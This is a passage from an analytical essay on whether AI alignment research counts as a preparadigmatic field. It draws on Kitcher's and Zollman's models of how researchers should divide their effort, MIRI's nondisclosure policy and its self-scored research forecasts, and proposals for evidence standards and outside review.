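and dividing the group pays only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. A division therefore makes sense if the group is large, if the methods respond quickly, or if their ceilings are close together.

### An illustration with a hundred researchers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Kitcher's formula. A field has 100 researchers and two agendas. With n researchers, agenda A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/t)) and agenda B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/t)). At most one agenda can succeed, so the chance that either does is the sum of the two probabilities. Here t, which is 1/k in Kitcher's notation, is the number of researchers needed to bring an agenda to about 63% of its maximum probability of success. A small t means that returns diminish quickly.

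| t | All 100 on A | 50 on each | Best division (A to B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 (57 to 43) |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 (67 to 33) |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 (85 to 15) |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 (100 to 0) |

When t = 20, the hundredth researcher on A adds about 0.0002 to the chance of success. The same person would add about 0.015 as the first researcher on B, about seventy times as much. When t = 200, the hundredth researcher on A adds 0.0018, slightly more than the 0.0015 they would add by starting B. The two contributions are equal when t is about 144.

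The best division of researchers depends on the ratio of the two ceilings. If both ceilings were ten times lower, the chances of success would fall but the best division would stay the same. So someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless should divide the researchers the same way as someone who thinks it is fairly easy, as long as they agree on the ratio and on t.

The inference from "no paradigm" to "many agendas" holds in one case, when nobody has any reason to prefer A to B. Their ceilings are then equal as far as anyone can tell, and under this formula an even split is best for every value of t. But researchers without a paradigm still have reasons to prefer some agendas, and they argue about those reasons. Once one agenda looks better, the best split depends on how fast returns diminish, which can't be inferred from the lack of a paradigm.

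Evidence about t has to come from the agendas themselves. Nate Soares has claimed that good support would make one of the field's visionaries only about twice as fast. If he is right, an agenda that depends on one person's unusual way of thinking has a small t, and adding people soon stops helping. The field may contain both this kind of agenda and a kind that needs engineers, large models and many careful experiments, and the second kind could probably use far more people.

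### When an agenda needs a critical mass

Kitcher also considered methods that make almost no progress until enough people have joined. In this version, an agenda reaches its ceiling with M people, and n people get it to the fraction 3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³ of that ceiling. Suppose M is 200 for both agendas. The chance of success is then 0.30 if all 100 researchers work on A, but only 0.14 if they split evenly between the two. Ten people would get an agenda less than 1% of the way to its ceiling.

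Here, complete ignorance is no longer a reason to divide people between agendas. If both ceilings were 0.45, putting everyone on an agenda chosen by a coin toss would give a chance of success of about 0.23, compared with 0.14 for an even split. If 50 people could bring an agenda to its ceiling, an even split would bring both agendas to their ceilings and would clearly be best.

This is the best mathematical argument for concentration. If agendas need a critical mass, scattered grants to individuals achieve very little, and a funder who wants variety has to pay for a whole team to work on a second agenda. Kitcher noticed that a lone scientist who leaves the popular method may achieve nothing, while the head of a laboratory can move a group at once.

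### What the calculation leaves out

The illustration assumes that A and B can't both work, which maximizes B's value as insurance. Real agendas may fail together. If the prospects of A and B are instead independent, the best division at t = 20 gives about 0.68, compared with 0.60 for putting everyone on A, so most of the gain from splitting disappears. If B could work only when A could also work, putting everyone on A would be best for any t.

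Counting research agendas is a poor way to measure how well a field has spread its risks. Lists of current alignment research treat steering and inoculation prompting as separate agendas. Steering changes a language model's internal representations while it runs, and inoculation prompting asks for mild misbehaviour in training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general. Both work on today's language models and aim at good behaviour in the average case, so if methods of this kind stop working on much more capable systems, the field will lose both at once.

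Deadlines also affect how many people should work on each agenda. If an agenda gains from researcher-years and not just from the number of researchers, halving the available time doubles t. In the table, moving from t = 100 to t = 200 would reduce the number of people who should work on B from 15 to zero. A deadline can also lower the ceiling of a slow agenda, which was Shimi's concern about agency. Short timelines are therefore at least as good a reason to concentrate on faster work as to pursue a variety of agendas.

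Some agendas may be parts of one solution. A method for supervising powerful systems might need interpretability tools to check that the systems are honest. If success requires both, the overall chance of success is the product of the two agendas' chances, so it falls to zero if everyone works on only one. The UK AI Security Institute gave a similar reason for funding work in many disciplines. Dividing the work for this reason requires the groups to produce results that fit together, which groups pursuing rival solutions don't have to do.

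The most serious gap is how anyone would know that an agenda had worked. Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one. Chemists could presumably do this for a molecule, but a field with no agreed standard for a good result can't count on it. One agenda might succeed without researchers on the others noticing, and the benefit of having continued it would be lost. The consensus that *Disagreements about Alignment* calls for is therefore useful alongside a variety of agendas. Researchers who pursue different agendas need to agree in advance on what success in each would prove.

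### The cost of accepting a false theory

Kitcher treated the choice between theories separately, because it involves two uncertainties: whether a theory will overcome its problems, and whether it is closer to the truth if it does. In a simplified model of this choice, the better-supported theory is true with probability q₁ and its rival with probability q₂, where q₁ + q₂ = 1. The community gains u₁ if everybody develops the true theory and loses u₁ if everybody develops the false one. If it divides, and one theory overcomes its problems while the other fails, it gains a smaller amount u₂. If neither succeeds, it gains nothing. With enough people on each theory, the true one overcomes its problems with probability p. Dividing is then better if

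p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

Suppose q₁ = 0.9, q₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.8 and p = 0.5. Dividing is worth 0.4 and committing is worth 0.8, so the community should commit. But if AI companies built a powerful system on a false theory of alignment, the loss could be far larger than the gain from being right. If the loss is 10 instead of 1, committing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so dividing is better even though one theory is nine times as likely as the other.

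This argument for variety depends on the stakes and not on any claim about paradigms. It is also weaker than it looks. Kitcher made what he called the very optimistic assumption that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, but that assumption may not hold for alignment, where a method might pass every test on current systems and fail on later ones. A company could also avoid much of the loss by waiting for better evidence, even if all its researchers followed the same agenda.

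### Prizes, grants and fashion

Nobody assigns all alignment researchers to their agendas, so knowing the best division is of little use unless people have some reason to move towards it. Kitcher argued that selfish motives might help. If everyone wants a prize for solving the problem, and all those on the winning agenda have an equal chance of getting it, each researcher's chance on A shrinks as more people join, and eventually some do better by switching to B. In the illustration with t = 20, this leads to 72 researchers on A and 28 on B, with a 0.81 chance of success, close to the best possible 0.83. With t = 200, everybody stays on A, which is the best division in that case.

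Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, revised this account by looking at how scientists actually distribute credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and anyone who was about to make it gets almost none. Strevens argued that this apparently unfair rule is especially good at allocating effort efficiently among research programmes. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that this argument assumes that findings replicate, while the rule discourages people from checking whether they do.

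Kitcher's model also assumes that scientists can see how many people are working on each method and judge how likely each method is to succeed. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who critique both models as part of their project *Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that small changes to two of the assumptions can undo the conclusions.

Alignment has no prize that goes to whoever turns out to be right, because no committee can yet identify who has solved the problem. Researchers respond instead to the rewards they can get now, and *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) lists grants and prestige among the things scientists consider when they choose what to investigate. If ten funders all like the same agenda, researchers may crowd into it even though nobody decided that they should. Funders who want variety have to consider what other funders support as well as the merits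 of each application.

### Zollman's doctors

Kitcher's model treats the researchers' opinions as fixed. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used simulations to study what happens when scientists learn from each other. The scientists are like doctors choosing between two drugs. They know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently prefer to many patients, sees the results of certain colleagues, and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

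Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed sooner but were more often wrong, because a run of bad luck with the new drug can persuade the whole group to drop it. Nobody then collects more data on it, so the group never discovers its mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, few of them see the bad results at once, and somebody is more likely to keep trying the new drug.

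Zollman later gave a historical example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from over a thousand patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, couldn't get the results published and eventually had to pay a fine. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established the bacterial cause in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

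But variety can last too long. In further simulations, Zollman gave some groups strong initial opinions, which also stopped them from dropping a good option too soon. Groups with both strong opinions and few connections often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that groups need "transient diversity", enough disagreement to test the options properly, followed by agreement, which a field of permanent rival schools never reaches.

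*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests how far the result depends on Zollman's settings. It finds that fewer connections help only when learning is especially hard. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage falls below two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and vanishes at 52.5%. Larger groups also gain less from having fewer connections. With 100 doctors and the drug's original success rate of 50.1%, fully connected groups reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and rings in all of them. The fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average, while the rings took 1,977.

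Alignment resembles the hard cases in some ways, since data are scarce and good methods are difficult to tell from bad ones. Still, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities match which settings. Their preferred remedies also don't require anyone to ignore good data. A few stubborn researchers can keep testing an unpopular option, or the whole field can demand more evidence before dropping it. Someone who wants to protect a neglected alignment agenda therefore doesn't need to keep its results, or anyone else's, off the forums.

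### Sharing opinions and copying success

*Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) uses one simulation to compare three ways researchers share information: passing on experimental results, averaging beliefs with colleagues, and reporting only whether they believe a hypothesis. Communication generally helped, except that reporting only belief generally left groups less accurate than if their members had not communicated.

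A forum comment that calls an agenda hopeless does little more than report a belief. Forum readers are only loosely comparable to Assaad's agents, because the agents treat every such report as equal to a new experiment, and most readers are more careful. The agents also keep receiving evidence whatever they believe, so they can't make the mistake of Zollman's doctors, who stop collecting data on the better drug.

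Newer simulations are more relevant to a field that struggles to recognise success. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists building theories of an artificial world, with each theory represented by a small neural network. The simulated scientists could see only how well a theory fit the data they had collected, while the experimenters could also measure how well it described the whole world. In some runs, the scientists preferred to copy parts of the theories that seemed most successful.

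This preference removed bad theories efficiently, but it also narrowed the range of theories the scientists explored, which kept them from finding better ones. All the groups overestimated their theories, and copying apparent success made the overestimates larger. The effect was stronger in more complex worlds. When Louis and Dubova let the scientists adjust their habits to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories' actual performance got worse.

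Alignment researchers who judge agendas by results on current models are in a similar position if the systems they care about behave differently from those models. People can't yet measure what they want to know, which supports keeping some researchers on agendas that look unsuccessful. This reason fits the state of the field better than the lack of a paradigm does. But a simulation of small networks can't establish how many people should work on those agendas.

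### The case for concentration

*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of these models, has evidence for both sides. It reports that simulations and laboratory experiments consistently find that variety helps with difficult problems. It also reports that variety has little value for easy problems, slows agreement and can leave a community polarised.

Someone who wants alignment researchers to concentrate on a few agendas can accept all of this and still argue that the drawbacks of variety are unusually serious in alignment. Researchers may have little time, so a method that takes a hundred times as long to reach the right answer is not much use. Large experiments may need teams that a divided field can't assemble. And many agendas that look different may share the same weakness, which would make the variety less valuable than it seems.

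People who favour concentrating research can also disagree about where to concentrate it. In the 2026 dispute over *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, the two sides disagreed about whether incremental work on today's systems helps to align far more capable ones, which in Kitcher's terms is a disagreement about the ceilings. Someone who thinks incremental work has almost no chance of aligning those later systems will see hundreds of people working on several incremental agendas as a single bad bet.

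A field could also put most people on a few agendas and pay a minority to look elsewhere. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists searching a landscape in which each point is a research approach and its height is how much the approach can reveal. "Mavericks" avoided approaches that others had already tried, while "followers" built on earlier work. Mavericks made the followers more productive, and mixed groups were ideal in many kinds of research.

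The right size for that minority again depends on how much an agenda gains from more people, which funders could try to estimate. Mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight have grown a great deal since 2021. If the larger teams now produce useful results nearly in proportion to their size, those agendas can probably use more researchers. If most of the useful results still come from a few people, the next researcher would be more useful elsewhere.

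## Whether the description excuses slow progress

Before deciding whether an agenda could use more people, a funder has to judge whether it is producing anything. Critics of the word "preparadigmatic" suspect that it lets researchers avoid this question. They argue that a preparadigmatic field has no agreed standard for judging whether research has failed, so a researcher with nothing to show after ten years can say that young sciences are always like this.

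Kuhn wrote that progress by a preparadigmatic field as a whole is very hard to find. But progress would be just as hard to find in a field where nobody was achieving anything, so the description may explain slow progress without giving any reason to expect better. Researchers who use it as an excuse also can't claim that their work has succeeded by an agreed standard, because the excuse assumes that no such standard exists.

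The charge is too quick, though, because a field with no agreed standard can still have standards. A school of thought can judge its own members, a researcher can say in advance what would count as failure, and some standards, such as deadlines, come from outside the field. The question is whether people who call the field preparadigmatic accept such standards. MIRI is the best case to examine because it believed the field's concepts were confused and left a long record of its attempts to clarify them.

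### Research that outsiders could not see

In its November 2018 update, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Nate Soares said that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining its work to outsiders took time away from research. He also doubted that MIRI's half-confused thoughts would help many people. He compared them to Faraday's notebooks, which most practical scientists could skip and wait for Maxwell's equations.

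Soares also worried that insights about alignment could help people build more powerful AI. His example of a harmless insight was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Programmers can use it to check the size of rounding errors, but it doesn't make any computation faster. By contrast, the people who developed machine learning relied on probability theory, even though it can't sort pictures of cats by itself. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find. Researchers mindful of this danger had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

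Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would help outside researchers less and get less feedback from them, donors would have less information for judging its work, and keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden. He hoped to offset some of the difficulty in recruiting and wasn't very worried about slowing down outside researchers. MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other drawbacks.

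Research is harder to evaluate when it gets less feedback and donors have less information. Soares had already conceded that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, and now many of the arguments would be private too. For example, he wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a problem about how an agent can trust a successor that it builds. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," but outsiders could not check the solution until then.

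The lack of shared standards contributed to the policy, though the policy did not depend on calling the field preparadigmatic. Soares didn't use the word, and he could have feared speeding up AI even if the field had been a mature science. But he wrote that withholding research would feel like a much greater loss if other people shared MIRI's confusions and were as concerned about them. Instead, most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about logical induction. He also knew of no venue in AI that would publish a paper whose main result was that its authors had become less confused. Outsiders didn't share MIRI's standards, so MIRI saw little point in showing them its work, and they were unlikely to adopt those standards without seeing the work.

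Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because MIRI's published work was also hard to judge. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, which assesses safety organisations for donors, describes MIRI's agent-foundations work as technical, abstract and rarely of immediate use. Readers therefore need a lot of faith in MIRI's long-term vision, and the review found the work's quality "hard to independently judge".

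### Kwa's reading of Kuhn

Thomas Kwa, who has worked at MIRI and the AI evaluator METR and is now at OpenAI, thinks some forum writers have misunderstood what Kuhn implies for researchers. Wentworth's guide tells people in a preparadigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining how they frame the problem. Kwa answers that a paradigm emerges when somebody does research that people in other schools recognise as impressive, which shows that at least part of that person's approach is right. In Kwa's view, it doesn't emerge from ideas spreading among researchers until everyone accepts some weighted average of them.

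Kwa therefore advises researchers to talk to colleagues mainly to learn which problems those colleagues consider important, and then to work on the problems using their own methods. He names one person for each of five clusters of alignment researchers: Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau. He recommends solving problems that people in every cluster think are important.

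If Kwa is right, the description does very little to excuse slow progress, because it gives researchers the demanding task of impressing people who reject their assumptions. This reading draws support from Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems that practitioners recognise as acute. But Kwa later added that researchers must first develop their own approach far enough to solve something, and he set no limit on how long that may take.

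The Leyden jar is also a difficult case for his advice. It became a shared problem only after it was built, so a school that worked only on problems its rivals already accepted might never have built it. Still, it seems fair to expect a school to eventually produce a result that impresses its rivals, even if it first spends years on ideas that only its members understand.

### Objections to the description itself

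A commenter under Adam Shimi's *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation* (2024) thought that alignment researchers had overrated the whole idea of preparadigmatic science, and that they could learn more from complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. The commenter gave five reasons:

1. Not everyone accepts Kuhn's ideas, and they have no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in his book. The commenter would reconsider if someone defined terms such as "normal science" precisely and tested them on data since the 1960s.
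2. Words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstandings.
3. AI safety aims to produce a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists who lack a common framework may disagree about what progress even means, but people in AI safety mostly agree about the end and are confused about the means.
4. Physicists can often find a concept, such as temperature, that makes the world obey simple laws. Agents are probably too complicated for that, so theories of them will look more like biology. Much of the work will come after researchers understand roughly what is going on, and can therefore communicate, but before they know the exact mechanisms.
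5. Until recently there were no artificial agents to study, so nobody could develop theories of agency that made testable predictions. Kuhn's account therefore fits interpretability, which already has systems to examine, better than it fits alignment as a whole.

The third reason matters most here. People who agree about the goal share at least one standard, because a method that produces a misaligned superintelligence has failed on anyone's theory. But nobody can apply this standard until a superintelligence exists, and by then it may be too late. Until then, researchers disagree about which results bring the goal closer. Apollo's engineers, by contrast, could test an engine on the ground and calculate from accepted physics whether it was powerful enough. The fifth reason has weakened since 2024 because researchers now have capable agents to experiment on. The commenter expected this, and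 thought Kuhn's ideas would become more useful as people learned to measure agency and misalignment.

Another commenter on LessWrong accepted the description and argued that, if alignment resembles chemistry before the atomic theory, the field will almost certainly throw away more than 80% of what it has written, and even that may be optimistic. In the commenter's view, this makes engaging with the field very unattractive, and well-informed outsiders should give it correspondingly little credit.

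The 80% is a guess, and work that a field later discards can still be useful, as it was when Newton drew on the early optical writers. But the commenter is right that someone who asks for patience because the field is at such an early stage can't also expect outsiders to put much trust in its present conclusions. Someone who replied accepted the point but said the subject was partly to blame, because nobody can run experiments on human extinction and AI has no equivalent of the settled physics that astronomers use to assess asteroid impacts.

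### How MIRI scored itself

MIRI did compare its expectations with what happened. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* lists several years of forecasts, first by Soares and then by Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations work. They forecast each year's progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and later scored it on the same scale. The table gives each forecast followed by the score.

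| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about a more capable successor) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

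Eight of the fifteen forecasts with scores were exactly right, and the average miss was just under one point. But for 2016 and 2017, repeating the previous year's scores would have been more accurate, missing by a total of 7 points compared with MIRI's 10. MIRI's researchers were particularly bad at predicting which of the harder areas would see progress. Fifteen forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the record fits the view that people at this stage of a field can't plan their discoveries.

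MIRI warned readers about one flaw in its presentation. For 2018 it had merged most of the work in the last three rows into one category, "robust delegation". In 2016 it had expected little from Vingean reflection and much more from the other two areas, but the opposite happened. These errors nearly cancel in the merged category, so the forecast is off by only one point.

A more serious limitation is that the people who set the research direction also scored its progress. They based the score mainly on how important they judged the year's best results to be. Logical induction appeared in 2016, and its area got a 5. A critic who thought logical induction had no bearing on safety could accept the 5 as a measure of progress towards MIRI's goals and still think the goals were wrong.

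The privacy policy then made the exercise less informative, because the scores left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) compares Garrabrant's forecasts with the progress shown in published work. In its fundraising text for 2018, MIRI called several recent public results "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. One of these, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, was about inner alignment. In 2020 Richard Ngo reported that many researchers considered inner alignment the hardest problem in the field. The paper did not solve the problem, but it helped get other schools to recognise it, which partly meets Kwa's test.

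### Four accounts of what the work was for

Supporters and critics of agent foundations often had different ideas of how it was supposed to help. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) drew on published papers and informal discussions to distinguish four arguments for the research.

| Case | What the research should achieve | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
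| Incidental utility | Some insights that help with safety | It may speed up AI more than it helps safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a finished theory | Other research clarifies concepts too, and an imprecise theory may be too remote from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
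| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly what any agent will do | The same doubts apply, and the theory has to cover every agent |

Rice and Manheim use logic to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict what an AI system x will do. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, which can be designed to suit the theory. Prediction requires P(x) to be true for all advanced systems, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands. A theory that failed for one such network would therefore be inadequate for prediction, but could still be adequate for precise specification.

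Several critics had objected to the more ambitious cases. Daniel Dewey, of Open Philanthropy, noted that AIXI did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems and suspected that MIRI's theories would be too demanding to use. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, expected them to remain too imprecise for anyone to build further layers of theory on them. Dewey's objection doesn't apply to someone who wants only to be less confused, but Shah's does, because he also argued that an imprecise theory is not enough to help with alignment. No MIRI researcher seems to have made the prediction case, though Wentworth has.

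An agenda with four justifications can survive the failure of three. If nobody finds a theory for building agents, supporters can say that the aim was deconfusion, which doesn't require a finished theory. If nobody seems less confused, they can fall back on incidental utility, which only complete uselessness would refute. This need not be dishonest, since research often turns out to be useful in ways nobody planned. But incidental utility means only that the research has some value, while the three stronger justifications hold that very capable AI can't be aligned without it. Someone who falls back on incidental utility has therefore given up the argument for putting agent foundations ahead of other work. A funder could ask applicants to choose one justification before the work begins.

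Rice and Manheim set out the disagreement without trying to settle it. They also say that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated the work, although it touches on philosophy, mathematics and computer science. MIRI had published its first agenda eight years before their paper.

### A negative verdict from inside

In 2022, someone speaking for MIRI wrote on LessWrong that its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, felt that their past alignment research had failed and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to take up themselves. According to this account, which neither man had reviewed, some of MIRI's work had produced results and some researchers were continuing it, but progress was too slow given how soon the leaders expected very powerful AI.

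This is good evidence against the strong version of the charge. In 2018 Soares thought the field was too confused even to name its problem precisely, yet he could still conclude a few years later that his work had failed. He and Yudkowsky compared their rate of progress with the time they thought was left, which doesn't require a paradigm. The evidence doesn't refute the weaker version, because outsiders could hardly have reached the same verdict about private research, and nothing in the field obliged MIRI to reach it at any particular time.

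The verdict also did not turn MIRI against this type of research. The same account expressed hope that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, including long shots, and said it would be crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope". Wentworth and Hubinger followed a similar grant rule. MIRI had meanwhile begun to share more of its thinking, partly because it had become less sure which path was best.

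### The hardest problems are hard to assess

The best defence of slow and obscure work is tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. After about a decade working on alignment, tsvibt thinks it is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done. The most important parts of the problem tend to be "illegible", meaning hard to state in a form that other people can assess, so people who work on them get less funding, fewer research positions and less mentorship. Minds are large and complicated, and many aspects of them are alien to anything people know how to think about. Basic questions, such as what values are, have received hardly any serious investigation.

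tsvibt warns that people who stick to neat experiments and mathematics "will be stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight". The image comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, though he dropped them somewhere else. Alignment researchers use "streetlighting" to mean choosing problems because they are easy to study, whether or not they matter.

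On this view, setting standards too early does harm. If funders reward scores on a test, researchers will work to raise those scores and neglect questions that have no test. If a patron in 1740 had paid electricians according to how precisely they measured attraction, the fluid theorists, who struggled to explain many attractions, would have earned little in the years before the Leyden jar.

The defence is right that importance and ease of assessment are different things, but it doesn't follow that illegible work is probably important. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of projects address something important, that 90% of these are illegible, and that 60% of the unimportant ones are illegible too. Then 9% of all projects are important and illegible, and 54% are unimportant and illegible. An illegible project therefore has a one in seven chance of being important (about 14%), compared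 with about 3% for a legible one. On these numbers, the defence gives a funder good reason to look among illegible projects, but the funder would still need some way to reject the six in seven that are unimportant.

In the same essay, though, tsvibt asks researchers to criticise their own ideas much more harshly than most do. tsvibt tells them to doubt their ideas until they find the fundamental reasons they can't work, and to notice when they hope an idea is good because it would bring in collaborators or money. tsvibt also concedes that the field has neither solved its problems nor worked out how to state them and choose between them.

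In the comments, tsvibt compared the field to ancient Greeks who want to reach the Moon. In this comparison, most current research on AI models is like making better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Most agent foundations research is like "mathematicians screwing around", which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. So tsvibt defends work on illegible problems, but not all the research that is meant to address them.

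### Judging work without a paradigm

People have built reliable standards from almost nothing before. Shimi's post recommends Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, a history of early thermometry. To make two measuring devices agree, researchers needed a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature. But without a thermometer they couldn't check that any point was fixed, and the temperature of boiling water, one of the obvious candidates, can vary. They started with imperfect devices anyway and repeatedly used what they learned to correct their initial assumptions.

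A reader argued that almost everything takes on the temperature of its surroundings, so almost anything can serve as a crude thermometer, and doubted that neural networks would be as easy to measure. Shimi replied that this oversimplified the history, but the post itself acknowledges that classical physics depends on regularities that most other subjects lack. Thermometry shows that people can begin to measure something before they agree on a standard, but not that this will work in every subject.

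Alignment researchers can begin by stating predictions. MIRI published its forecasts, but they would have been much more useful if it had also said what it would conclude from several years of low scores. Even deconfusion can be tested this way. Soares holds that it passes from one person to another, so a successful result should leave its readers with a clearer concept. Someone who claims to have clarified what it means to "reason about the real world" could ask twenty researchers to sort thirty AI systems by that description, with only some of the researchers reading the new account first. If those who read it agree with one another no more than the others do, the account has probably not removed any confusion. Greater agreement may mean that it has, although people can also come to agree on a mistake.

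Kwa's test adds the opinion of people outside the school. Before a project starts, a funder could ask researchers from two or three other schools whether they would care about a solution. The test works better for recognising success than for choosing what to fund, because other schools can't yet see an illegible problem. If a grantee has impressed nobody outside the school after one year, that is weak evidence of a lack of progress, but it is stronger evidence after ten years.

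Adversarial review is the method tsvibt recommends most strongly. In the "Builder/Breaker game", one person proposes a design for a useful and safe AI, and another looks for a reason it can't work. Beginners should mostly play with complete designs, because a designer who works on one component can easily shift the difficulty to another without noticing. The players don't need a common theory, since they only have to agree that a particular flaw is real. Stuart Armstrong's argument against a plan for learning human values worked roughly this way.

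However, this kind of review can reject designs without showing that the remaining ones are good, and it may end work on a sound idea that is still half-formed. The forums may already have too much of this criticism. One forum writer observed that most people who do MIRI-style research think most of the others are doing it all wrong, and that the forum rewards finding fault with someone else's framework more than building a useful one.

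### A code for safety claims

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes formal rules for this research. Navaie argues that most AI research has to show what a system can do on average, whereas safety research has to show what a system will not do, even in rare cases or under attack. A safety claim therefore needs stronger evidence when its failure would be worse or harder to reverse. The proposed code has eight principles, a scoring scheme and four levels of disclosure for research that is dangerous or commercially confidential. It is meant to make researchers document their claims so that others can check them, not to certify that any system is safe.

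In a pilot, Navaie looked for five practices in ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on the central claim | 0 |

The most striking result is that none of the ten papers cited an independent replication. Even with so few papers, this suggests that the true rate is below about 28%. But the measure puts new work at a disadvantage, because a paper can't cite an independent replication of a result it is the first to report unless its authors arranged one before publication. There is also no matching count for ordinary machine-learning papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment is worse. Navaie assessed all ten papers alone, and a study of at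 least thirty with a second assessor is in progress.

Navaie also had eight papers scored against the full code, and the scorers reached a kappa of 0.79, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If they would have agreed on half the items by chance, a kappa of 0.79 means they agreed on about 90%. People can therefore apply the code consistently. This doesn't show that papers that score well are more often right, and Navaie presents the audit only as evidence that the scoring is feasible.

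Because these rules concern how researchers check claims, people can adopt them without first agreeing on a theory. Several levels of disclosure would also have given MIRI options between publication and secrecy, such as review by a few trusted outsiders. But the pilot covered training from human feedback, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, where researchers make claims about existing systems. A paper that offers only a clearer concept may contain no safety claim to audit, so the code would most help the part of the field that is already easiest to judge.

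### Review by friends

Celia Ford made a broader complaint in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in the AI publication Transformer in December 2025. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the research in question. Ford describes a field with its own training programmes, donors and forums, where researchers often share offices, friends and partners, and warns that people in it may mistake groupthink for truth. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Other critics have compared studies of "scheming" AI systems to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped for a result read too much into what they saw.

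The researchers in Ford's article mostly defend themselves by citing how fast the field moves, not its lack of a paradigm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years in other fields. Traditional review has also got worse, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to share a result before a journal has reviewed it, but weaker reasons for never asking a sceptical stranger to read it.

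Counts of papers give mixed evidence on how insular AI safety research is. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers, so the link between the two communities depends on very few people. *What holds AI safety together?*, which mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found the leading AI companies surprisingly insular but universities at the centre of the network. Among safety papers accepted at major conferences, five of nine had a known safety organisation or funder behind them in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so about five in six now have no known backing of this kind. None of these counts includes forum posts, where much of the conceptual research appears and is still reviewed mostly by other forum members.

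## Whether alignment has outgrown the description

Around 2019, when alignment researchers began to call their field preparadigmatic, they had no very capable AI systems to examine, and each school reasoned about a different imagined machine. Most of them now study large language models, train them by similar methods, and score them on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Someone could reasonably conclude that a field with shared objects, methods and measures is no longer preparadigmatic.

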